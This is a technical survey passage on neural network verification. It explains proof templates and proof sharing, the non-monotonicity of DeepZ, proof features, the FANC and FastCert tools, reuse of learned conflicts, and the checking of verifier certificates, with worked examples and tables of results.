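4. If the verifier can't prove the property from the box, multiply the box's radii by a factor β below 1, and search for the largest β that makes it valid.

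In the example network, the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5, with both inputs within ε of 0. DeepZ gives y ≤ 3ε, so the search stops at ε = 0.5. The true maximum is 2ε, so the property holds up to ε = 0.75. At the hidden layer, a1 and a2 each lie in [−0.5, 1]. Their bounding box allows y = 2, so the box isn't valid. Shrinking it about its centre with β = 2/3 gives [−0.25, 0.75] for each neuron, and then y ≤ 1.5.

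This template is not maximal. Step 4 moved all four faces, but the lower ends have no effect on an upper limit for y. If we move them back to −0.5, the box remains valid and covers input squares up to ε = 0.375 instead of 0.25. It also covers the inputs with x1 = 0 and x2 between −0.75 and 0.75, some of which lie outside the square that produced the template.

Fischer and colleagues get several templates for one image by dividing the pixels into groups and running the procedure once per group, letting only that group change. Ugare and colleagues do the same with square patches of pixels. Their search typically takes five to ten trials per template.

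### Unstable neurons limit the growth

Suppose the template is placed just before a ReLU. If a neuron is unstable in a query's shape, it is also unstable in every template that contains the shape, because a wider interval still includes both signs. Das and colleagues point out that when a template covers many queries, every neuron that is unstable in any of them is therefore unstable in the template. Each unstable neuron loosens the bounds in the suffix, so a template that covers all the queries may be too loose to prove the property.

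In networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, the number of neurons that stayed stable usually dropped quickly at the first layer as the share of queries considered grew. It dropped much less at later layers, which makes a large template more feasible there. But stability isn't enough, because the ends of the intervals have to match as well as their signs. In networks for colour photographs with standard or adversarial training, many neurons in early layers were stable across queries, but few queries fitted the template.

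### Why binary search can miss the largest region

An analysis is monotone if a smaller starting shape never gives a larger result. In the notation used earlier, R1 ⊆ R2 implies A(R1, f) ⊆ A(R2, f). Box analysis is monotone because widening an input interval never moves the ends of later intervals inwards.

Binary search for ε depends on the analysis being monotone. When a trial fails, the search discards all larger values, and when one succeeds, it discards all smaller ones. Successes and failures can alternate if the analysis isn't monotone, but if it is, a single threshold separates them and the search can locate it as precisely as desired.

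DeepZ is not monotone, and one neuron is enough to show it. Let y = ReLU(z) − 0.6z. (As before, a shifted ReLU can pass z on unchanged, and DeepZ follows it exactly.) On the range [−1, 1], the DeepZ slope is 0.5 and the ReLU output is 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e, where e is the new error term. Subtracting 0.6z leaves

y = −0.1z + 0.25 + 0.25e,

which lies in [−0.1, 0.6]. On the larger range [−1, 1.5], the slope is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The terms in z now cancel, leaving y = 0.3 + 0.3e, which lies in [0, 0.6].

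| Range of z | DeepZ slope | DeepZ range of y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | [−0.1, 0.6] | [0, 0.6] |
| [−1, 1.5] | 0.6 | [0, 0.6] | [0, 0.6] |
| [−1, 2] | 0.67 | [−0.07, 0.8] | [0, 0.8] |

The property y ≥ −0.05 is true for every z, but DeepZ can prove it over the range [−1, u] only for some values of u. It succeeds for u up to about 0.10, fails up to about 1.28, succeeds again up to about 1.86, and fails beyond that. A binary search between 0 and 2 tries u = 1 first, fails, and moves down. It ends near 0.10 and misses the larger provable ranges, where u is between about 1.28 and 1.86.

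The result is still sound, because the verifier proved the property for the value that the search returns. Fischer and colleagues accept binary search as a best effort. Ugare and colleagues instead try powers of 1/2 for ε, and report that a value below the best one works well in practice.

### How a template can add precision

Suppose [−1, 1.5] is a stored template for y ≥ −0.05 and a new query reaches layer k with the range [−1, 1]. DeepZ fails to prove the property if it continues from [−1, 1], but the query is still proved because its range lies inside the template. If the same monotone analysis checks the template and runs the query, it can't fail this way, because it can prove the property from any shape inside a template it has verified.

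Templates can therefore prove additional properties as well as save time. Fischer and colleagues mention that checking the templates with a more precise verifier than the one used for queries could also prove more properties. They leave this to future work because they expect it to need a significantly different approach from their speed-focused one. There is little sign of a gain in practice so far. Ugare and colleagues say their tool FANC proves the same number of properties as DeepZ alone.

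In this example, a verifier could also get the gain without a template. A line of slope 0.6 is allowed on [−1, 1] too, and it gives y the range [0, 0.6]. DeepZ's area rule gives a slope of 0.5 instead.

### Proof features

*Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) examines what a robustness proof is based on. The shapes that a verifier computes involve thousands of neurons, so the paper looks only at the penultimate layer, the last one before the output scores. Projecting the verifier's shape onto each neuron in that layer gives an interval, which the paper calls a proof feature.

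Pruning a feature means setting its neuron's outgoing weights to 0, so that the neuron no longer affects the output. A non-empty set of features is sufficient if the verifier still proves the property with all the other features pruned. A minimum set is a sufficient set with the fewest features. A layer of n neurons has 2^n subsets, which is too many to try them all.

A proof for the pruned network does not carry over to the original one. In the example network, the property y ≤ 3 means that the margin 3 − a1 − a2 is never negative. If we prune a1, the margin becomes 3 − a2, which is at least 1, so a2 alone is sufficient. But a1 can only reduce the margin, so pruning it makes the property easier to satisfy, and a proof for the original network also needs an upper limit on a1. Even the empty set would pass the test here, because the constant 3 is already positive, which is why the definition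 requires a non-empty set.

### The SuPFEx algorithm

SuPFEx, the algorithm that Banerjee and colleagues propose, looks for a small sufficient set without trying every subset. It first ranks the features. For one wrong class, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. If neuron i has coefficient c in this margin and its interval is [l, u], its priority is

|c| · max(|l|, |u|).

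Pruning a neuron can't change the verifier's bound on the margin by more than the neuron's priority, whichever other features remain. One verifier run gives all the intervals needed to compute these priorities.

The algorithm maintains a list of candidates, which at first contains every feature, and a list of features to keep. At each step it tests whether the kept features and the higher-priority half of the candidates are sufficient together. If they are, it discards the other half. If not, it moves the higher-priority half to the kept list and continues with the rest. Each step halves the candidates, so 1,000 neurons take about ten verifier calls. The kept features and the remaining candidates are always sufficient together, so the final set is too.

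The result need not be a minimum set. Suppose the margin is −1 plus the contributions of four neurons, with a box at the penultimate layer:

| Neuron | Contribution to the margin | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| A | [−3, 6] | 6 |
| B | [4.5, 5] | 5 |
| C | [0.5, 1] | 1 |
| D | [0, 0.2] | 0.2 |

With all four neurons, the margin is at least −1 − 3 + 4.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. The algorithm tests A and B, finds a lower bound of 0.5, and discards C and D. It then tests A alone, gets −4, and keeps both A and B, although B alone would give 3.5. A has the highest priority because the score measures the size of a contribution and ignores its sign, but in the worst case A lowers the margin.

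### How few features were enough

In the version published the following year under the same title, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) renamed the algorithm ProFIt and compared its priority score with ordering the features randomly and with ranking them by the gradient of the verifier's output. They took 500 test images per network, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.02 for the digits and 0.2/255 for the photographs, and generated the proofs with α-CROWN. The table gives the average size of the sufficient set over the properties proved.

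| Data and training | Neurons in the layer | Random order | Gradient order | ProFIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 100 | 20.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, PGD (adversarial) | 1,000 | 93.3 | 13.7 | 6.0 |
| MNIST, COLT (adversarial and certified) | 100 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP (certified) | 100 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 100 | 30.4 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 100 | 31.2 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
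| CIFAR-10, COLT | 250 | 30.1 | 18.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP | 256 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

These sets of features are much smaller than the theory guarantees. The 2023 paper proves an upper bound on their size, and this bound averaged 218 features for the PGD network with 1,000 neurons. Using DeepZ on the same network, the algorithm found sets with a mean size of 5.57 features and a median of 3.

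On the CROWN-IBP networks, even a random order leaves fewer than ten features, so the priority score helps less. The counts exclude neurons whose interval is [0, 0], so perhaps few neurons in these networks are active near any given image.

### What pictures of features can show

Banerjee and colleagues then made pictures of the top-priority feature to see which pixels it responds to. In the 2023 paper, they averaged the gradient of the neuron's output over 100 random images from the input region. They call background pixels spurious and the object's pixels meaningful.

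For standard networks, the pictures highlighted parts of the object and many background pixels. For CROWN-IBP networks, they showed little background but missed parts of the object. The pictures for PGD networks highlighted less background than those for standard networks, and the ones for COLT networks came closest to highlighting the object alone. The 2023 abstract concludes that proofs of standard networks rely on spurious features, while certified training filters out even meaningful ones. The 2024 version says more cautiously that standard networks rely more on spurious features and that certified training sometimes removes meaningful ones.

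The pictures are weak evidence about the proofs. The averaged gradient depends only on the network, and the verifier only helps select the neuron. That selection hardly depends on which verifier is used. In the 2023 comparison, DeepZ and box analysis agreed on the top feature in at least 97 per cent of cases for every robustly trained network. Banerjee and colleagues take such agreement as a sign that their findings don't depend on the verifier, but it also suggests that the pictures describe the network more than any particular proof.

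A large gradient at a pixel also doesn't mean that the proof relies on that pixel. If a neuron is very sensitive to a background pixel, its interval gets wider, which usually makes the proof harder. The proof succeeds despite that sensitivity. The background also matters to the class, since adding a few strokes to the empty part of a 3 can turn it into an 8.

The 2024 version instead measures how the midpoint of the neuron's interval moves when a pixel is allowed to change more. As defined, this is 0 for any neuron that depends linearly on the pixels, so the measure responds only to nonlinearities in the network. In the example network, if x1 may move by up to ε1 around 0 and x2 by up to ε2, z1 lies between −(ε1 + ε2) and ε1 + ε2. The midpoint stays at 0 for any ε1 and ε2, although z1 depends on both inputs.

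The comparison between training methods is also visual. It relies on representative images and doesn't measure how much of the gradient falls on the background. But Banerjee and colleagues repeated it with networks of the same architecture and reached the same conclusions, so differences in architecture probably don't explain the pattern. The pattern fits earlier findings that adversarially trained networks respond more to features people recognise, and it is better read as evidence about the networks than about their proofs.

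### Pruning with a guarantee

More recent work uses proofs instead of pictures to identify which input features a decision needs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a set of input features that, when fixed, guarantee the prediction while the others vary within a given limit. Dropping any feature from the set removes the guarantee. Finding such an explanation leaves the network unchanged. Unlike with pruning neurons, a smaller explanation is a stronger result, because freeing another pixel makes the claim harder to prove.

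Finding such a set takes many verifier calls. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) speeds up the search by reusing information from earlier queries. It is harder to show that a pixel is needed, because that requires an actual counterexample. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) found that on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard method produced no counterexamples in several hours per image.

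The tool FaVeX sorts the features into three groups: those the verifier proved free to vary, those with a counterexample, and those for which it ran out of time. It lets the undecided features keep varying during later queries, which gives the search for counterexamples more freedom. In a medical example with nine features, the standard method returned features 6, 7 and 9 but had a counterexample only for 6. The new method found counterexamples for 6, 8 and 9 and left 7 undecided. On one digit image, the pixels with counterexamples outlined a recognisable change from one digit to another.

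Researchers have also pruned conditions at hidden layers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites 2024 work by Geng and colleagues, who remove redundant conditions, while preserving correctness, from activation patterns of the kind used to verify ACAS Xu. Dropping a condition lets more points match the pattern, so pruning a shape here also enlarges it.

Some verifiers write out a proof as a series of lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks these proofs by removing lemmas that the final result doesn't use, then reducing the list of earlier facts on which each remaining lemma depends. This makes the proofs substantially smaller on several benchmarks and adds a reasonable amount of running time. The network and the property don't change, so the smaller proof still establishes the original claim.

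## Reusing a shape for other inputs and for modified networks

To prove that a digit classifier withstands any change to a 2 × 2 patch of pixels, a verifier has to cover every position of the patch. A 28 × 28 image has 27 × 27 = 729 positions, and each needs its own proof for its own input region. An ordinary verifier starts each proof from scratch, even though the regions are closely related. A template with enough slack can replace the later part of most of these proofs, and it can still be useful after the network changes.

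### When one shape contains another

Subsumption means that the shape computed for a new query lies inside a stored template. By the soundness theorem, that query needs no further analysis. Fischer and colleagues call this reuse of a proof "proof sharing".

Subsumption can happen even when neither input region contains the other. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A uniform perturbation of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1. A patch region lets four pixels take any value and fixes the rest. The patch region includes images with a white pixel where the original has a black one, so it does not fit inside the uniform region.

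At the first layer, though, the patch usually has the smaller effect. If all 784 weights into a neuron have the same size w, the uniform perturbation can move the neuron's input by up to 784 × 0.1 × w = 78.4w in either direction, while the patch can move it by at most 4w. With unequal weights, the patch's interval can extend beyond the uniform perturbation's only if the four pixels' weights make up more than a tenth of the neuron's total absolute weight. But one such neuron is enough to prevent a match.

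Fischer and colleagues measured how often the patch shape lies inside the shape of the uniform perturbation, using box analysis on a robustly trained digit network with five layers of 100 neurons. They picked 1,000 images for which the verifier could prove robustness to the uniform perturbation, and two random patch positions for each. The table gives the percentage of patch shapes that fit inside.

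| Uniform perturbation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.4 | 72.9 | 77.7 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| 0.2 | 62.9 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 86.1 | 86.6 |

Box analysis is monotone, so a shape that lies inside another at one layer stays inside it at every later layer, and the match rate can't fall from one layer to the next. Fischer and colleagues conjecture that new matches keep appearing because shapes become looser with depth, which leaves more room inside them, and because the neuron values of similar images move closer together as the network turns pixel details into features that matter for the class.

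### The matching algorithm

Before the queries for an image begin, the algorithm makes one or more box templates, as the previous section described. It then handles each query in three steps.

1. Propagate the query's input region to layer k.
2. Compare the resulting shape with each template in turn, and stop with a proof as soon as one contains it.
3. If none does, continue from the same shape to the output, as an ordinary run would.

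Templates can also sit at several layers. A query that matches nothing at layer 2 then moves on to layer 3 and tries again.

On a digit network with seven layers of 200 neurons, one template at each of layers 2 and 3 matched 94.1 per cent of the patch queries, nearly all of the 97.0 per cent that DeepZ could prove. The average time per image, including the time to make the templates, fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. On a network of the same size for colour photographs, DeepZ could prove only 42.2 per cent of the patch queries, and the templates matched 33.7 per cent. Across both data sets and two network sizes, the templates made verification 1.2 to 2 times faster.

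### The speedup formula

Fischer and colleagues proposed a simple model of what the gain depends on, and Das and colleagues give it in a tidier form. Suppose there are r queries, the network has L layers, and propagating a shape through one layer takes time ν. Without templates, the total time is rLν.

With m templates at layer k, the total time is

λmLν + r·(kν + ηm + (1 − ρ)(L − k)ν).

The first term is the time to make the templates, where each takes λ times as long as a full run through the network. Every query then takes kν to reach layer k and ηm for comparison with the templates. A share ρ of the queries finds a match and stops. The others continue through the remaining L − k layers. Dividing the time without templates by the time with them gives

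speedup = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

Only the last term in the denominator saves time. It is the share of queries that match, multiplied by the share of layers that a match skips. Moving the template to an earlier layer lets each match skip more layers, but usually fewer queries match.

Which effect is stronger depends on the network. In the five-layer network above, if we count the output as a sixth layer, a match at layer 1 skips five layers out of six. The saving is then 0.614 × 5/6, or 51 per cent of the work. At layer 5 it is only 0.827 × 1/6, or 14 per cent, so the first layer would be the best place for the template. In the seven-layer digit network, which Fischer and colleagues analysed with DeepZ, layer 1 turned out to be the worst of the four layers they compared:

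| Template layer | Speedup achieved | Speedup if every query had matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.62 |

Adding templates raises ρ but increases both overhead terms. With two templates per layer instead of one, the match rate on this network rose from 94.1 to 94.6 per cent, and the time per image rose from 1.11 to 1.41 seconds. With four, the match rate was 95.0 per cent and the time was 3.49 seconds, longer than the verifier took without templates.

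Extra templates are more useful when the queries differ more. When rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction were divided into 200 small ranges, one template matched 38.0 per cent of the ranges and three matched 58.5 per cent. Verification took 11.79 seconds without templates, 9.15 with one and 8.34 with three.

The more queries there are, the less work making templates adds to each one. Fischer and colleagues combined small changes in rotation, contrast and brightness and divided the resulting region more and more finely, from 64 queries per image to 1,000 by the count of Das and colleagues. The speedup grew from 1.6 to 2.9, but the match rate also rose, from 73.1 to 94.9 per cent, so the number of queries was not the only cause of the greater speedup.

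At the other extreme, proving robustness to a uniform perturbation takes only one query per image. Making a template for that image takes at least one full run, so λ is at least 1. With r = m = 1, the denominator is greater than 1 whatever the match rate, so the template always slows the verifier down.

### Templates for images not yet seen

A template made in advance could still help with uniform perturbations if it covered many images. Fischer and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. For the training images of each digit, they computed the shapes at a hidden layer, grouped similar ones and enclosed each group in a box. They checked every box with an exact solver, then merged pairs of boxes as long as the solver could still prove the property for the result.

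With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, and at most 25 templates per digit and layer, these boxes matched up to 60.6 per cent of the test images. Verifying the whole test set took 241 seconds instead of 292. With changes of up to 0.1, they matched up to 49.2 per cent, and verification took 258 seconds. These times exclude making the templates, so the method saves time overall only if enough new images are verified afterwards.

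When the solver found a counterexample inside a box, a variant of the algorithm used a linear inequality to cut off the counterexample and kept the rest of the box. The resulting templates matched up to 65.2 per cent of the images, but the total time was slightly longer because the inequalities take time to check. Although the solver is more precise than DeepZ, Fischer and colleagues did not prove more images robust this way.

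### Carrying templates to a modified network

Developers often simplify a trained network before they deploy it. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to 0. Both change the function that the network computes, so a proof about the original does not cover the new version. FANC, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, uses the original network's templates as first guesses for the new one. All the queries concern variations of one image.

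1. Run that image through the prefix of the new network. This is an ordinary run with numbers, so it takes very little time.
2. Put a small box of radius d around the resulting neuron values, and join it with each template. The join of two boxes is the smallest box that contains both.
3. Propagate each widened template through the suffix of the new network, and discard those from which the analysis no longer proves the property.
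4. Use the remaining templates in the matching algorithm, running each query through the new prefix.

Only the choice of shape carries over. On the new network, step 3 proves the suffix obligation again and step 4 proves the prefix obligation, so the result is sound however much the weights have changed. A poor choice of shape only wastes time.

In the worked example from the section on templates, the hidden values were x3 = 5·x1 + 5·x2 and x4 = 5·x1 − 5·x2, and the template T = [0.5, 3.5] × [−2, 1] covered three input boxes. In the second modified network of Ugare and colleagues, the weight from x1 to x3 is 6 instead of 5, and the shape for the first input box no longer fits in the template along x4. The following weights, which are partly a stand-in with convenient numbers, reproduce this:

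x3 = 6·x1 + 5·x2 and x4 = 5·x1 − 6·x2.

| Input box (x1 × x2) | x3 | x4 | Inside T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.1] × [0.3, 0.4] | [1.5, 2.6] | [−2.4, −1.3] | no |
| [0.05, 0.15] × [0.15, 0.25] | [1.05, 2.15] | [−1.25, −0.15] | yes |
| [0.2, 0.25] × [0.25, 0.3] | [2.45, 3] | [−0.8, −0.25] | yes |

The image at the centre of the first box is (0.05, 0.35). The original network maps it to (2, −1.5) and the new one maps it to (2.05, −1.85). A box of radius 0.6 around the new point is [1.45, 2.65] × [−2.45, −1.25], and joining it with T gives [0.5, 3.5] × [−2.45, 1]. This widened template contains all three shapes.

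The template is valid if every point in it satisfies the property o1 > o2, where o1 = ReLU(x3) + 1 and o2 = ReLU(x4), as before. Widening added only negative values of x4, which the ReLU turns into 0, so o2 still lies between 0 and 1. Since o1 is still at least 1.5, the template is valid.

Either step could have failed. With a radius of 0.5, the template would reach down only to −2.35, and the first shape would still extend beyond it. If the modification had also lowered the constant in o1 from 1 to 0.4, o1 could be as low as 0.9 while o2 could reach 1. FANC would then discard the template and run all three queries to the end.

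Ugare and colleagues also measure how far apart two networks are. For a given image and layer, they divide the largest change in any neuron's value by the largest absolute value among the original neurons. At the hidden layer of the example, this ratio is 0.35/2 = 0.175. The distance between two networks is the maximum of this ratio over all layers and a chosen set of images. They use it to predict whether FANC will save time, and it has no role in the proof.

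### How much time FANC saves

Ugare and colleagues compared FANC with plain DeepZ on two fully connected and two convolutional networks. The queries covered 2 × 2 patches and sets of three pixels, as well as rotation and brightening for the digit networks. FANC was up to 4.1 times faster on quantized networks, with a median speedup of 1.55 times, and up to 2.8 times faster on pruned networks, with a median of 1.48.

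These figures compare the times for a single network and exclude the time needed to make the templates. The next table also gives end-to-end speedups, which include that time. For quantization, the end-to-end task is to verify the original network and one quantized version. For pruning, it is to verify ten networks with between 0 and 90 per cent of the weights removed.

| Network | Quantized, single network | Quantized, end to end | Pruned, end to end |
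|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.57–4.13 | 1.56–2.35 | 1.73 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.28–2.51 | 1.17–2.06 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00–1.75 | 0.99–1.30 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.19–1.41 | 1.07–1.20 | 1.36 |

For a single modified network, the typical gain on colour photographs is thus between 10 and 30 per cent. The gain grows with each further network that uses the same templates.

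Widening the templates raised the average speedup from 1.26 to 1.5. After widening, roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the templates were valid on the quantized digit networks, but only about half were valid on most of the CIFAR-10 networks. The lowest share, 28 per cent, was for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, where FANC saved little or no time.

FANC can make several templates per image, each from a different square of pixels, so that it has alternatives when some fail the check. On average, this made verification 1.04 to 1.27 times faster than using one template for the whole image, depending on the type of query and modification. It did not help on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where one template for the whole image matched more queries than several smaller ones. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a small area of the image, so a template made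 from one square of pixels leaves no room for changes in neurons that depend on other areas, at least until later layers combine them.

Heavier pruning can end the speedup abruptly. On the fully connected digit network, FANC was 2.78 times faster than DeepZ with 60 per cent of the weights removed, 1.09 times faster with 70 per cent removed, and slightly slower with 80 per cent removed. Between 60 and 70 per cent, the distance from the original network rose from 0.10 to 0.16. But at the same distance of 0.16, FANC was still 1.48 times faster on the convolutional digit network. The distance therefore helps to compare versions of one network, but no single threshold applies to all networks.

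FANC gives no overall speedup for perturbations of all pixels, because these involve too few queries to make up for the time spent on templates.

The networks in these experiments were also easier to verify than most. For their patch tests, Fischer and colleagues and Ugare and colleagues trained networks with certified patch defence, which makes patch queries easier to prove. Ugare and colleagues left out networks without robust training because verification mostly failed on them even before any modification.

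### Jointly stable neurons

In an August 2026 study, Das and colleagues examined how well templates work on a wider range of networks. They compared six training methods on each of the two data sets and looked for a measure to explain the differences. They started from the limit described in the previous section, that a template must contain every unstable neuron of every query it covers.

Their measure, jointly stable neurons, is the fraction of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least p per cent of the queries. For example, a layer might have four neurons, with four queries that each make one neuron unstable.

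- If it is the same neuron every time, the other three are stable in all the queries. The measure is 75 per cent at p = 100, and a template for all four queries needs only one unstable neuron.
- If each query makes a different neuron unstable, no neuron is stable in all of them. The measure is 0 at p = 100, and the template needs four unstable neurons.

In the second case, the measure is still 100 per cent at p = 75 because each neuron is stable in three of the four queries. So a steep fall as p increases is a sign that different queries make different neurons unstable.

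Das and colleagues plot this measure beside the subsumption rate for each layer and find that in most cases both are high or both are low. Both are usually lower at the first layer than at later ones. Networks with standard or PGD training generally have lower match rates than those with certified training. Match rates also differ among certified training methods. At layer 2 of the digit networks, about 80 per cent of queries match for the network trained with TAPS, compared with less than 60 per cent for the one trained with patch defence.

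Joint stability can mislead in both directions. It can be high where few queries match, as in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks from the previous section, which had standard or PGD training. In the digit network trained with CURE, it dropped at the highest values of p even though 60 to 80 per cent of the queries matched from layer 2 onwards. A low value at p = 100 rules out a good template for all the queries, but a template that covers three quarters of them is still useful.

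The measure would also miss a neuron that is always on for some queries and always off for others. Such a neuron counts as stable in each query, but a template that covers all the queries has to include both signs. Das and colleagues found no such neurons in their experiments.

### Choosing template layers by sampling

The same study tested a fixed policy based on the earlier work, with one template at each of layers 2 and 3. It used the large pixel-set queries described above, up to 75,000 per image. Verification with this policy ranged from 1.91 times faster than the plain verifier to 14 per cent slower.

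The slowdowns occurred where almost no shapes matched a template. With ρ = 0, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + overhead), so a speedup of 0.86 means an overhead of about 16 per cent. Each image has so many queries that making the templates adds very little to this, so most of the overhead must come from comparing each shape with the templates. That comparison is short for a single query but still noticeable next to a fast analysis of seven layers.

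FastCert, the tool that Das and colleagues propose, decides separately for each image where to put templates. At each candidate layer, it tries one, two and four templates and estimates the match rate from 200 sampled queries. By the speedup formula, templates save time only if

ρ > (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k).

In a network with eight layers and an overhead of 5 per cent, for example, the match rate must exceed 6.7 per cent at layer 2 and 40 per cent at layer 7. FastCert keeps the layers that pass this test. If none pass, it runs the verifier without templates.

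The table shows some of the results, as speedups over the plain verifier.

| Network and analysis | Fixed layers | FastCert |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large patch-defence network, DeepZ | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, standard training, DeepZ | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| MNIST, PGD training, DeepZ | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, convolutional patch-defence network, DeepZ | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, standard training, boxes | 0.87 | 0.98 |
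| CIFAR-10, PGD training, boxes | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The PGD digit network benefits most from a better choice of layers. Its subsumption rate was 0.5 per cent with the fixed policy and 88.7 per cent with FastCert. For the last two rows, no useful templates exist, and FastCert only adds the time needed to search for them.

FastCert was faster than the fixed policy in 46 of 48 combinations of network, domain and query generator, tied in one and was slightly slower in one. On average, it was 1.13 times faster. Where templates did not help, the average slowdown compared with the plain verifier fell from 10.1 to 1.6 per cent.

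The formula behind these decisions assumes that every layer takes the same time. With zonotopes, later layers often take longer, so a match may save more time than FastCert estimates. Das and colleagues suggest estimating the time for each layer separately.

### Reusing search trees and learned conflicts

Templates make an incomplete verifier faster. A complete verifier can spend most of its time splitting the problem into cases, and other tools reuse those splits instead of templates.

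One of them is IVAN, a 2023 tool from some of FANC's developers. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes how IVAN reuses case splits that succeeded on one network to verify a related one. This is sound because a split on a neuron covers both signs of its input, whatever the weights are, so the leaves of the old search tree still cover the whole input region. The verifier has to prove the property again at each leaf, but it can skip the inner nodes, where its earlier attempts failed. The tree for y > 0.5 in the section on convex shapes had three leaves among its five nodes, so a slightly modified network might need three verifier runs instead of five. If the proof fails at a leaf, the verifier can split further there.

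*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, from March 2026, keeps the network fixed and varies the query. It reuses conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states for which the verifier has shown that no input in the region violates the property. In the example network, suppose the property is y ≤ 1.5 and both inputs are within ε of 0. If both neurons are off, y is 0, so "both off" is a conflict.

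A conflict found for ε = 1 also holds for ε = 0.7, because the smaller square contains no new inputs. A conflict found for ε = 0.7 may not hold for ε = 1. At ε = 0.7, having the first neuron on and the second off gives y = x1 + x2, which is at most 1.4, so this combination is a conflict. At ε = 1, the input (0.9, 1) produces the same combination with y = 1.9, which violates the property. A conflict therefore carries over only if the new input region lies inside the old one and the old query already forbade every output that the new one forbids.

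A logic solver stores the conflicts and checks them at each node of the new search tree. If a node contains a known conflict, the verifier drops that node immediately. The solver can also deduce the states of other neurons. For example, if "both off" is a conflict for two neurons and the first is off, the second must be on in any violation.

Tests in the verifier Marabou covered three tasks that produce series of related queries.

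- The search for the largest provable ε around a digit image became 1.35 times faster on average. The verifier finished 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, compared with 160 without reuse.
- Repeatedly splitting the input region, for queries about a spacecraft docking controller, became 1.92 times faster.
- In the search for small sufficient explanations, the final sets hardly changed, with 844 features on average instead of 849. The verifier often reached smaller sets sooner, however.

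Conflicts would be of little use for the patch queries at the start of this section. Neither of two patches at different positions contains the other's input region, and a uniform perturbation of 0.1 contains neither, so no conflict carries over. A template can still cover them all, because the comparison takes place at the hidden layer. Templates and search trees can also help after the weights have changed, provided the verifier repeats the proofs, while a conflict may be false for the new network. If the network is unchanged and the new input region lies inside the original one, however, a conflict needs no new proof.

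## Checking a certificate and trusting the verifier

All the proofs described so far depend on the verifier being sound. For example, the soundness theorem for templates holds only if the analyzer never leaves a reachable point out of a shape. Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they contain mistakes. Someone who receives only the verdict "proved" can't find such a mistake without analyzing the whole network again, but with the right stored data they can check the proof.

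### Checking a chain of shapes

Suppose the verifier stores one shape for the input and one after each layer. The first shape must contain the input region, each layer must map its shape into the next one, and the last shape must contain only allowed outputs. Each condition involves at most one layer, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the shapes.

With boxes, checking a layer means applying the box rule to one stored box and comparing the result with the next stored box. For a network with 784 inputs and seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, checking all the hidden layers takes about 800,000 multiplications. A box analysis requires the same multiplications, so storing the boxes saves no work. The advantage is that a checker can be a much shorter program than a verifier.

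A chain of boxes can't prove more than box analysis either. Box analysis is monotone, so if the chain passes the check, box analysis from the input region also stays inside the stored boxes and proves the property. Storing tighter ranges from another method doesn't help, because in the example network even the exact ranges of a1 and a2 imply only y ≤ 4. To confirm DeepPoly's bound of 3, the checker also needs the linear relations that DeepPoly used.

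### Proving a linear bound with multipliers

Four facts are enough to prove y ≤ 3. Two are DeepPoly's upper lines, one comes from the network's weights and one from the input region. The table shows each fact already multiplied by the number in the second column.

| Fact | Multiplier | a1 | a2 | z1 | z2 | x1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 − z1/2 ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
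| a2 − z2/2 ≤ 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| z1 + z2 − 2·x1 = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The sum is a1 + a2 ≤ 3, which is the property. Given the facts, a checker needs only the four multipliers. It checks that no inequality has a negative multiplier, which would reverse the inequality, and then adds up the columns. An equation can have a multiplier of either sign.

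The checker must also confirm the facts themselves. The two upper lines are valid only if z1 and z2 stay between −2 and 2, so these ranges need multipliers too. For example, adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives z1 ≤ 2. If a faulty verifier stored the range [−2, 0.5] for both neurons, the upper lines would become a ≤ 0.2z + 0.4, and a similar sum would appear to prove that y ≤ 1.2, although y reaches 2. The addition would be correct, so only a check of the ranges would reveal the error.

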